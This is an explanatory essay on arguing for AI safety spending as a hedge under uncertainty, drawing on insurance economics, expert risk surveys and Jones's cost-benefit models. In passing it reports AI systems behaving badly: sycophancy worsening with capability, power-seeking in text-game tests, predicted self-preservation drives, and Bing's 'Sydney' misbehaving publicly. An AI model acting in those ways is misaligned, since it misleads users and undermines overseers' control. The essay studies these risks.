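# Arguing for AI Safety Spending as a Hedge Rather Than from a Forecast

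## What does it mean to argue for AI safety spending as a hedge?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. It includes testing, monitoring, security and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Companies, governments and charities fund this work. People who want them to spend more can argue from a forecast of harm, or they can present the spending as a hedge, meaning protection worth having even though nobody can say how large the danger is.

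A safety director at an AI company who asks her board for $100 million could justify the request with a forecast. She might say there is a 10% chance that one of the company's systems will cause a $20 billion accident in the next ten years, and that her programme would cut that chance to 9%. That one-point reduction would lower the expected loss by $200 million, twice what she is asking for.

Or she could argue for the spending without giving an estimate. The company's systems are growing more capable and work with less supervision every year, so a serious accident is becoming more likely. She can't tell the board whether the chance is 1% or 30%, but she can point out that the company can afford to spend $100 million and that a bad enough accident would put it out of business.

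The request with the numbers is a forecast argument, meaning a case for safety spending that depends on a specific probability, date or amount of harm. The board has to believe the 10%, the $20 billion and the cut of a tenth. A board member who puts the chance at 2% will value the same programme at $40 million and vote no. The request without the numbers is a hedge argument, which depends on the risk's direction and possible severity but not on a single estimate of its size. The board has to believe that the risk is rising, that the worst case is ruinous, that the programme would reduce the danger, and that the price is affordable.

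The hedge argument still needs some numbers. If the accident would cost $20 billion and a safety programme removes a tenth of the risk, spending $100 million on the programme breaks even when the chance of the accident is 5%. A board member who votes yes on the hedge version is acting as though the chance is at least about that high, the loss is bigger, or ruin is worth paying extra to avoid. She doesn't have to name and defend a single figure, as long as most of the plausible figures are high enough to justify the spending.

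### Three kinds of protection

Advocates of AI safety spending like to call it "insurance", a word economists use more narrowly. *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes three things a person can buy against a loss.

Market insurance is a contract that pays money after a loss and leaves the chance of the loss unchanged. An AI developer buys market insurance when it takes out a liability policy that compensates customers after one of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) deletes their records. Self-insurance is spending that lowers the size of a loss if it happens. The developer self-insures by keeping offline backups, so that customers lose an afternoon of work instead of their business. Self-protection is spending that lowers the chance of a loss, such as training the agent to ask before it deletes anything.

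A little algebra shows why self-protection is the odd one out. In the version of the model on the blog Healthcare Economist, the chance of a loss is p(e), where e is what the buyer spends on protection, and p falls as e rises. The size of the loss, L, stays the same. A buyer with wealth W and a utility function U then picks the e that maximises

p(e) · U(W − L − e) + (1 − p(e)) · U(W − e).

The buyer of self-protection spends e whether or not the loss occurs. This makes the worst case less likely but slightly worse, because an unlucky buyer loses L on top of the e already spent. Market insurance softens the worst case by moving money from the good outcome to the bad one. Risk aversion, the ordinary reason for buying insurance, therefore does not necessarily justify buying self-protection. The case for self-protection depends on how much each dollar lowers p.

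Most alignment research is self-protection. Training a model not to deceive its users, or searching its internal workings for signs of hidden goals, is meant to make a disaster less likely, but it doesn't compensate anyone if the disaster happens anyway. Some other safety work, such as limiting how many systems an agent can reach, is self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller. The classification depends on which event counts as the loss. A fast shutdown procedure is self-insurance if the loss is an agent escaping from its test environment, because it limits the damage, but it is self-protection if the loss is human extinction, because it makes extinction less likely. Self-insurance against extinction is impossible because extinction can't be made less severe.

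Spending on alignment research is like buying insurance in that the buyer accepts a modest, certain cost because a large loss is possible, and a year without a disaster doesn't prove the spending was a mistake. But unlike an insurance policy, which promises a sum in writing, money for alignment may lower the chance of catastrophe a great deal or not at all, and the buyer may never find out which.

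A payout would also do little if the loss were human lives. Cook and Graham pointed out that Ehrlich and Becker's theory dealt with goods that markets value properly, and that economists lacked a similar theory for unique or irreplaceable things. Governments also often have no insurer to buy from. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, applied the same categories to countries that protect their own security. A related analysis, *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity*, found that without market insurance, even the meaning of a "fair price" for protection needs rethinking. A finance ministry has no market premium to use as a guide to what AI safety should cost.

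### Why the size of the risk is in dispute

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes the most recent large survey of AI researchers' risk estimates, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2024. They questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

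Those headline shares don't show how widely answers varied, which is easier to see in the group's previous survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) collected predictions from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the distribution for the 1,321 who answered the general question about extinction or disempowerment. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. An advocate could honestly quote either 5% or 16% to a board, and neither figure would show how much the researchers disagreed.

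The 2024 result of "over half" may not reflect growing alarm, because in 2023 the share giving at least 10% already ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on how the question was worded.

Critics have also objected to the surveys' wording, for example in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, replies in its *FAQ* that it asked about outcomes like extinction in four variants, and that the medians were 5%, except for one at 10%. That is a good defence of the median, but the answers are still just as spread out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists the self-selection of respondents as a further weakness of expert surveys.

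Asking an open question gives a different picture. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI and concluded that they were not fixated on existential threat. The two findings are compatible, since a researcher can put a 5% probability on extinction and still worry mostly about disinformation.

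Well-known individuals disagree partly because they are answering different questions. *Will AI kill us all* (Klainerman, 2026) collects several estimates from autumn 2026. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and gave no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates should not be averaged. Still, the 1,321 researchers in the 2023 survey gave widely varying answers even though they were all asked the same question in the same words.

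*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines why estimates of P(doom), slang for the chance of an AI catastrophe, vary so widely. It notes that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, puts it at effectively zero. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, two thirds of them academics, and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They believe that future systems will have no goals of their own and that operators can switch off any that misbehave. People in the other see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control. On a five-point scale of agreement with "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29.

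The least worried experts also knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AIs with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field takes this as a reason to teach the concepts. The survey can't show that teaching would change minds, since people who already worry about AI are the ones who read about it. Only 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers, about ten respondents in all, came through a single safety fellowship. The most worried respondents were also slightly weaker on ordinary machine learning.

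If Field is right about the clusters, more polling won't settle the size of the risk, because the experts' probabilities follow from what kind of thing they think a future AI will be, and they disagree about that. Asking a chatbot won't settle it either, and a manager who tries will get a number that doesn't show this disagreement. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. But 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published human opinion.

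*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents an economic model of AI developers that either race one another or follow a common rule on speed. In the model, coordination lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points if that chance is assumed to be 75% at full speed, and by 21 points if it is assumed to be 25%. A hedge argument can use this result because coordination helps in both cases. But the ranking of the model's one-sided scenarios reverses between the two assumptions, so a government choosing among those scenarios would need to know how large the risk is.

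Researchers agree more about what to do than about how likely a catastrophe is. In Field's survey, 77% said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% said that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements, and people who hold both views are the natural audience for a hedge argument. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

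### People who argue this way

In the best-known example, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability or date, which helped people with different estimates to sign it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who signed, put the chance of catastrophe at 20% that year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists his estimate alongside the 10–25% given by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who also signed.

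In September 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued that a loss of control over AI was possible, without saying how likely it was. In an essay about AI agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, he wrote that this outcome is "entirely possible if we do not act", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. The same article quotes the US Treasury's answer to calls for a slowdown: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". The Treasury didn't dispute the danger Ball described, and he had given no figure to attack. It objected that a pause is unavailable. Advocates who argue without a forecast should expect objections of this kind, about whether the protection works and what it costs.

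Many advocates mix the two arguments. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI to found an alignment nonprofit, once spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level, which is a forecast. By September 2026 he was warning of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He no longer gave a probability, but he still gave a rough date that critics can hold him to.

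### Soundness and persuasion

Judging whether the hedge argument is sound requires different evidence from judging whether it persuades people. Its soundness depends on the premises that the safety director's board had to accept. Field's clusters already give a reason to question the first premise, since someone who expects AI to remain a controllable tool may doubt that the risk is rising. Economics is relevant to the other premises. Charles Jones, for instance, has estimated how much spending such a risk would justify, and real options theory addresses when waiting to learn more is worth more than acting now.

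Whether the argument persuades people is an empirical question. The evidence includes what boards and legislatures have paid for when the loss was rare and hard to measure, and how people in experiments react when a speaker gives a range instead of a single number or calls a policy "insurance". In this area, good arguments often fail to persuade people and bad ones often succeed. Shoppers buy extended warranties on toasters, and families on flood plains go without flood cover. The safety director could lose the board's vote with a good argument, or win it because "insurance" sounds prudent and nobody asked what the $100 million would prevent.

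## Is the direction of the risk known?

A hedge is worth its price only if it reduces the risk. The case for AI safety spending therefore depends on three claims: AI can cause severe harm, the spending reduces that harm, and the reduction is worth more than what people give up to get it. Critics rarely reject all three, so the right reply depends on which one they doubt.

### Can AI cause severe harm?

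Few experts deny outright that AI poses a severe risk. Yann LeCun comes close, and *Wizards and prophets of AI*, an essay on why smart people disagree about the danger, describes the psychologist Steven Pinker as dismissive too. The same essay puts the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's implied estimate of doom at under 2%. Even a 1% chance of human extinction is a severe risk, so an estimate like Aaronson's doesn't contradict the claim.

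Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) object on different grounds in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, arguing that the greatest risks from a technology usually come from the people who control it. The harm could still be severe if they are right, but this changes which work is worth funding, because alignment also helps developers with bad intentions. A totalitarian government can do more damage with a surveillance system that obeys it reliably than with one that keeps failing. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call this the "bad principal problem" in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. Someone who worries mainly about such governments could agree that AI is dangerous and still think that some alignment work makes it more dangerous.

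### Safety research that speeds up AI

Many safety techniques also make AI more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, can teach it to refuse dangerous requests and to write better summaries. A more useful model earns more money, which its developer can spend on training a more capable one.

Guest and colleagues describe other routes. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, may help detect deception, but the inventors of one method for handling longer texts wrote that their method "would not have been possible" without ideas from that field. Warnings about powerful AI can also attract people who want to build it. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic started those companies partly because they worried about AI risk.

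The usual reply is that a few accidental discoveries by safety researchers add little, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable. This argument is more convincing for interpretability than for RLHF, which companies used to make products that customers would pay for.

Safety money can also be wasted without speeding anything up, if it pays for improvements that would have come anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) scored 26 chat models on general capability, using tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, and checked whether the more capable models also did better on safety tests. The correlation with capability was 82% for a test of moral knowledge, 81% for one of resistance to common misconceptions and 79% for one of helpfulness in conversation. A company could probably have raised all three scores by training a bigger model.

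But the more capable models scored worse on resisting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear (a correlation of −67%), and on a test of harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text adventure games (−50%). The models are now old, and correlations between models can't show what any piece of research causes. Still, a funder who wants a hedge would do better to pay for work on sycophancy, which was getting worse as models improved, than for work on moral knowledge, where scores were rising anyway. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) has a checklist with a similar test for individual projects, in which researchers explain how their work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities.

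### Safeguards that encourage risk

Drivers who wear seat belts may drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) raises the same worry about AI. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review by Hedlund, who found that risk compensation happens in some settings and not in others. It depends on whether people notice the safety measure, how well they think it works, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour, and how much control they have. All four factors seem to make it likely in AI companies, which build the safeguards, test them, profit from releasing early and choose the release date. However, nearly all the research is about injuries and health, so applying it to companies is a guess.

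Competition could make the effect stronger. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model, by Robert Trager and others, in which companies trade safety against performance. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance less dangerous, so companies push performance further to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole safety gain. Risk rises overall only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely to hold in practice. A big enough breakthrough does reduce risk, because further performance eventually costs too much to pursue. Small improvements help most when companies are reckless, because they are already pushing performance as far as they can.

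Safety work can also raise the risk to everyone else when a company has no rivals. Suppose a company would earn $2 billion by releasing a model, and an accident would cost it $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. If the chance of an accident is 30%, the company expects to lose $3 billion, more than it would earn, so it doesn't release the model. If safety work then cuts the chance to 10%, the company's expected loss falls to $1 billion and it releases the model. Everyone else's expected loss rises from zero to $9 billion. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley". They suggest licensing, because a regulator could block the release at 10% and allow it once further work had cut the chance to, say, 1%.

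Safeguards can also hide a problem. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, misbehaved in public in 2023. Microsoft could probably have used existing techniques to make it less blatantly misaligned, but Guest and colleagues think it may have been good for the world that the company did not. The episode did little harm and alerted people to a problem that those techniques might not fix in more capable systems.

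*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that without regulation, only cautious companies will adopt new safety techniques, which will slow them down and let reckless companies take the lead. This argument is hard to combine with the objection that safety research speeds AI up, because reckless companies will also want a technique that makes products better, and a technique that slows companies down isn't doing much to accelerate AI. A critic needs to say which kind of technique the money would fund.

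### What slower AI would cost

Some safety measures delay AI, and with it better medicine and higher living standards. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which appeared in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), asks how much risk of extinction those gains would justify. In his first model, society chooses how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year, consumption grows at a rate g and there is a chance δ that everyone dies. The best policy is to keep going until

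v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v starts at roughly 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. Eventually more growth isn't worth the danger.

Jones assumes that AI would make consumption grow by 10% a year. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, the ratio of growth to risk (g/δ) is 10, so it is worth running the AI for a while, and how long depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (logarithmic utility), society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2,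 society should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5 and society should never turn the AI on.

Jones says his two risk figures are "completely made up". With logarithmic utility, the lower figure implies running the AI for 40 years, and the higher one implies not running it at all. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to decide whether to stop AI without forecasting the risk.

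In his second model, society takes the extinction risk only once, when AI is launched. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9% to raise growth from 2% to 10%. Immediate unlimited consumption would raise that limit only to 7.1%, because well-being has a ceiling in this model. A year at today's average consumption gives a person 6 units of well-being, and a year of unlimited consumption would give only 7. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds similarly little tolerance for extinction risk when risk aversion is above one, even if AI makes the economy grow much faster.

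If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, the largest acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%, or from 1.9% to 26.5% with a risk-aversion coefficient of 3. The ceiling on well-being applies to each year of life, so it limits what people gain from consumption but not what they gain from living more years. Jones writes that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk.

Most of the jump comes from the effect of a lower death rate on the discount rate. Jones discounts the future by an effective 1% a year, and a 1% death rate makes the total 2%. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more (2 ÷ 1.5). A 75% chance of that future has the same expected value as the original future with certainty, so the longer lives alone would justify a 25% risk of extinction.

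Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, goes further by counting only the life expectancy of people alive today. He compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and points out that 170,000 people die every day. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom's more detailed models let safety improve with time, and many of them favour a short delay.

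In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that this ignores future generations and assumes that people mostly want to maximise their own well-being. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble. Bostrom does say he is leaving future generations for later work.

Counting future generations doesn't always favour caution, though. In Jones's scenario with unlimited consumption and halved mortality, giving the future more weight raised the largest acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because everyone born later would live longer too. But his second model only compares launching AI now with never launching it. A society that could wait ten years for a safer system would lose only ten years of benefits. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay while safety work lowers the risk. His model also assumes that society makes one collective decision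 about AI, which *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma model* calls "a big if".

These results are about whether to use AI, and they don't count against safety work that doesn't change the pace of AI. In Jones's second model, the value of launching is the chance of survival multiplied by the value of life with successful AI. If AI would double people's lifespans, each percentage point of survival is worth more, so the same benefits justify both accepting a larger risk and spending more to reduce it. Jones left safety spending out of this paper and modelled it separately in 2025.

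### Does deep uncertainty mean things will be fine?

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can forecast how AI will turn out. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, Cowen (2023) points out that nobody at the start of printing foresaw its effects. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also argues that the world is leaving a long period of stability whatever happens with AI, so we can't keep things as they are. He concludes that "we should take the plunge".

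In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accuses Cowen of reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander argues that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what it would do, but that would not be a good reason to assume we were safe.

Alexander considers three ways to improve Cowen's argument and rejects each. The first is that no invention has ever wiped out humanity, so the starting estimate of the risk should be very low. Alexander replies that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors, which would suggest a starting estimate near 100%. The second is that extinction is one possibility among a hundred and so has a 1% chance, but then anyone could lower the estimate by thinking up more possibilities. The third is to assume that the chance is zero until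 someone proves otherwise. Alexander says doctors reasoned this way early in the Covid pandemic, when they treated a lack of studies on human-to-human spread as a reason not to worry.

He is right that ignorance doesn't imply safety, but his own rule has a similar weakness. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. That counts two possibilities instead of a hundred, and the answer still depends on how one divides them. His 33% estimate of extinction comes from thinking about AI in particular rather than from this rule. A commenter on another response to Cowen's essay drew the more modest conclusion that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

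Cowen also says that pessimistic stories come easily because destroying things is easier than creating them. That may explain why people find such stories persuasive, but it is also a reason to worry about a powerful new technology.

Cowen and Alexander disagree less about safety spending than their exchange suggests. In a passage that Alexander doesn't quote, Cowen supports "constructive work on the problem of alignment" and says he has funded some of it. But he opposes slowing AI down. According to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he argues that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over an uncertain risk. A safety director asking for $100 million for research could accept all of Cowen's views described here.

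### Which spending has the clearest direction?

The safest measures to fund reduce danger without making AI much more capable or delaying its benefits. Examples include security that stops thieves from copying a powerful model, the ability to withdraw a model after release, research on power-seeking, and research on detecting when a system behaves in unfamiliar ways. Guest and colleagues recommend all four, though they note that experts disagree about which research helps most. Testing for dangerous behaviour also qualifies if a bad result can stop a release, but otherwise it may only reassure people.

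It is less clear whether training models to be generally helpful and obedient raises or lowers risk. This training prevents some accidents, but it also makes AI more profitable, so companies have a strong reason to pay for it themselves.

Policies that change the pace of AI or the terms of competition are the hardest to judge. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, calls work on AI safety and governance "robustly positive", but says that delay could raise or lower total risk, because advanced AI might protect people from other dangers such as engineered pathogens. Timing also matters. In the scenario modelled in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a one-month pause reduces risk early on but increases it after about month 16.

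Governance is too broad a category to assume that every policy in it reduces risk. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In this model, weak safety rules that apply only to the specialists can make the final product less safe, while suitable standards for both can make it safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for computing power reduce safety if more capable systems are much harder to make safe. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that telling countries how advanced their rivals are can raise or lower the risk.

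## How much spending does an uncertain risk justify?

A government that knows a safety programme will reduce danger still has to decide how much to spend on it. Charles Jones had earlier modelled whether society should use AI at all. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he assumes that AI will go ahead and asks what share of national income should go towards making it less likely to kill everyone.

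Jones begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans cut back on work, travel and shopping to avoid it, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many AI experts think the chance of an AI catastrophe is at least 0.3%, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that Americans would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

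The comparison with Covid is loose. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, points out that Covid clearly killed people and that the cost of fighting it was well defined, while the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less obvious what the money would buy. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves. A country that pays to prevent extinction also protects every country that pays nothing.

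### Jones's calculation

Jones's main argument is based on the value of a statistical life rather than on the pandemic. This value is the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death, about $10 million in the United States. If 100 people each face a 1% chance of dying, one death is expected, so removing the danger is worth $10 million to the group, or $100,000 each. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, it is roughly 5–10% of income a year.

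That is the value of removing the whole risk, and no safety programme is likely to do that. Jones therefore models a person with income y who spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. The chance of extinction is δ(x), which falls as x rises. If the person survives, the rest of their life has value V, discounted by a factor β because it lies in the future. They choose x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV.

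At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good as it would have done in consumption:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · βV.

The left side is the well-being lost by consuming a dollar less, and the right side is the extra chance of survival that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) · c gives

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v,

where s is the share of income spent on safety, v is the value of remaining life divided by consumption, and η measures how well the spending works. If η is 0.01, spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level.

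Jones uses numbers that he considers cautious, setting η at 0.01 and the risk at 1%. He values a life at $10 million, which is about 180 times annual consumption of $56,000. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. The value of η is the least certain of the three, and Lashkari marks it with two question marks. Governments have long experience of valuing lives, but nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of alignment research removes.

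In the full model, returns diminish as spending rises. The baseline assumes a 1% risk that materialises after ten years. Half of it is unavoidable whatever anyone spends, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. In slides from August 2025, Jones translates this as a fall in the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

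| Assumption | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of the avoidable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one more present-day population | 29.5% |

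Better safety research can lower the best amount, as the 12.5% shows, because society gets most of the available protection for less money.

Jones finds that the best amount to spend falls to zero if the avoidable share of the risk is a fifth of its baseline value, if the money works a fifth as well, or if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. He has since told a general audience that the size of the risk is unclear, but that society should act because the risk is "not zero" and life is so valuable (Gilson, 2026). That argument also applies to a risk of 0.1%, for which his model justifies no spending.

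### A problem with the baseline

The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of life that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. Removing the whole 1% risk would be worth only $100,000 to each of them, and the programme removes just a third of it, which is worth about $33,000.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones counts ten years of spending when he works out how far the risk falls, but he compares the cost with a life worth 180 times *one* year's consumption, as though people paid for only one year. A life is worth only 18 times ten years' consumption. The August slides have the same mismatch, and Jones repeats in the abstract of the published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers.

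Counting all ten years of costs has the same effect in his equation as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8% then applies to a 10% risk, and the 8.3% to a 5% risk. The best amount is zero for a 1% risk, and for any risk below about 2.4%. The simple product needs a similar correction. Its 1.8% is a share of one year's consumption, about $1,000 a person in total, so spread over ten years it is 0.18% a year.

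The case for large spending still holds for anyone who accepts the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. But someone who thinks the risk is 1% can no longer rely on the baseline, so the size of the risk matters more than Jones's published figures suggest.

Jones may also be too pessimistic about how much the first dollars would achieve. In August, he said it was straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. If the United States spent that much every year for ten years, the $1 trillion would have to save 100,000 expected American lives to be worthwhile at $10 million a life. That means cutting a 1% extinction risk by 3%, and Jones's baseline implies a cut of only about 1.2%. But the field is small, and its first trillion dollars would probably achieve more than its tenth. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications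 are about safety, and puts current safety spending at close to zero as a share of world GDP.

Whether $1 trillion would remove 1% or 3% of the risk therefore matters as much as the size of the risk, and people know even less about it. The main uncertainty in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is how productive safety research is.

*The Economics of p(doom)* also finds that even at a risk of about 1%, a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger. This much larger figure is what safety would be worth if it could be bought. It doesn't mean that spending 10% of consumption on the research available today would be worthwhile.

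### Does uncertainty add anything?

So far the risk has been a known number, but the hedge argument is for people who don't know it. In Jones's model, not knowing the risk isn't itself a reason to spend more, though many supporters of the argument feel that it is. Expected well-being is linear in the risk, meaning that each extra percentage point does the same amount of harm. So if a government must set its budget before it learns the risk, and can't revise it later, the best budget depends only on the average risk.

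Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2%. A given budget removes the same fraction of the risk either way, so it does no good if the risk is 0% and twice as much good at 2% as it would at 1%. On average, it does as much good as it would against a risk known to be 1%. The government should therefore spend the same amount as it would against that known risk, which is 15.8% of GDP in Jones's original figures.

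Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk (from 0% to 2%), the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. The units problem applies here too, but a more important limitation for this question is that each run finds the best budget for someone who already knows that run's values. That person spends nothing if the risk is 0% and 23.2% of GDP if it is 2%. The average of those two budgets is 11.6%, but a government that didn't know which of the two risks it faced should spend 15.8%.

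The 8.1% is therefore an average of the budgets that 10 million well-informed governments would choose, and no uninformed government should treat it as its own best budget. A government that can't tell whether it is in the 33% of cases where safety spending is pointless has to weigh the money wasted in those cases against the lives saved in the others. A critic therefore can't conclude from the 33% alone that waiting is prudent.

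Uncertainty can still justify more spending by raising the average probability. A probability can't fall below zero but can be far above a low best guess, so doubt tends to pull the average up. For example, an official's best guess might be 1%, but she might also see a one-in-ten chance that the pessimists are right and the risk is 30%. Her average is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. With ten years of costs counted properly, the recommended spending in Jones's model is zero at her best guess and about 5.6% of GDP at her average.

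The same reasoning favours using the 2023 survey's mean of 16.2% rather than its median of 5%. If a government gives every researcher's answer equal weight, a few very high answers raise the expected number of deaths above what the median implies. The government might have good reasons to give those answers less weight, but it shouldn't ignore them just because most researchers disagree.

This counts in favour of the hedge argument. The official never had to settle on 1% or 30%, but she did have to say how likely the pessimists were to be right, and the best budget depends on her answer. If she had given them one chance in a hundred, her average would have been 1.3% and the best budget would have been zero. She can avoid choosing a weight only by using a rule that needs no probabilities, such as minimax regret, which picks the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is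 smallest.

### Losses that grow faster than the hazard

A wider spread of possible outcomes around the same average does justify more spending when doubling the hazard more than doubles the harm. Suppose an AI-assisted attack on a power grid causes a blackout, and the damage grows with the square of its length as hospitals run out of fuel and food spoils. One day costs $1 billion, five days cost $25 billion and ten days cost $100 billion. A planner who is sure the blackout would last five days expects to lose $25 billion. If it is equally likely to last zero or ten days, the average length is still five days, but the expected loss is $50 billion. A measure that shortens any blackout by a tenth is worth twice as much in the second case.

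Jones's model treats the loss from extinction as a fixed amount, so this effect does not arise there. It is more relevant to accidents and attacks that people survive, which could cost anything from a few million dollars to several trillion.

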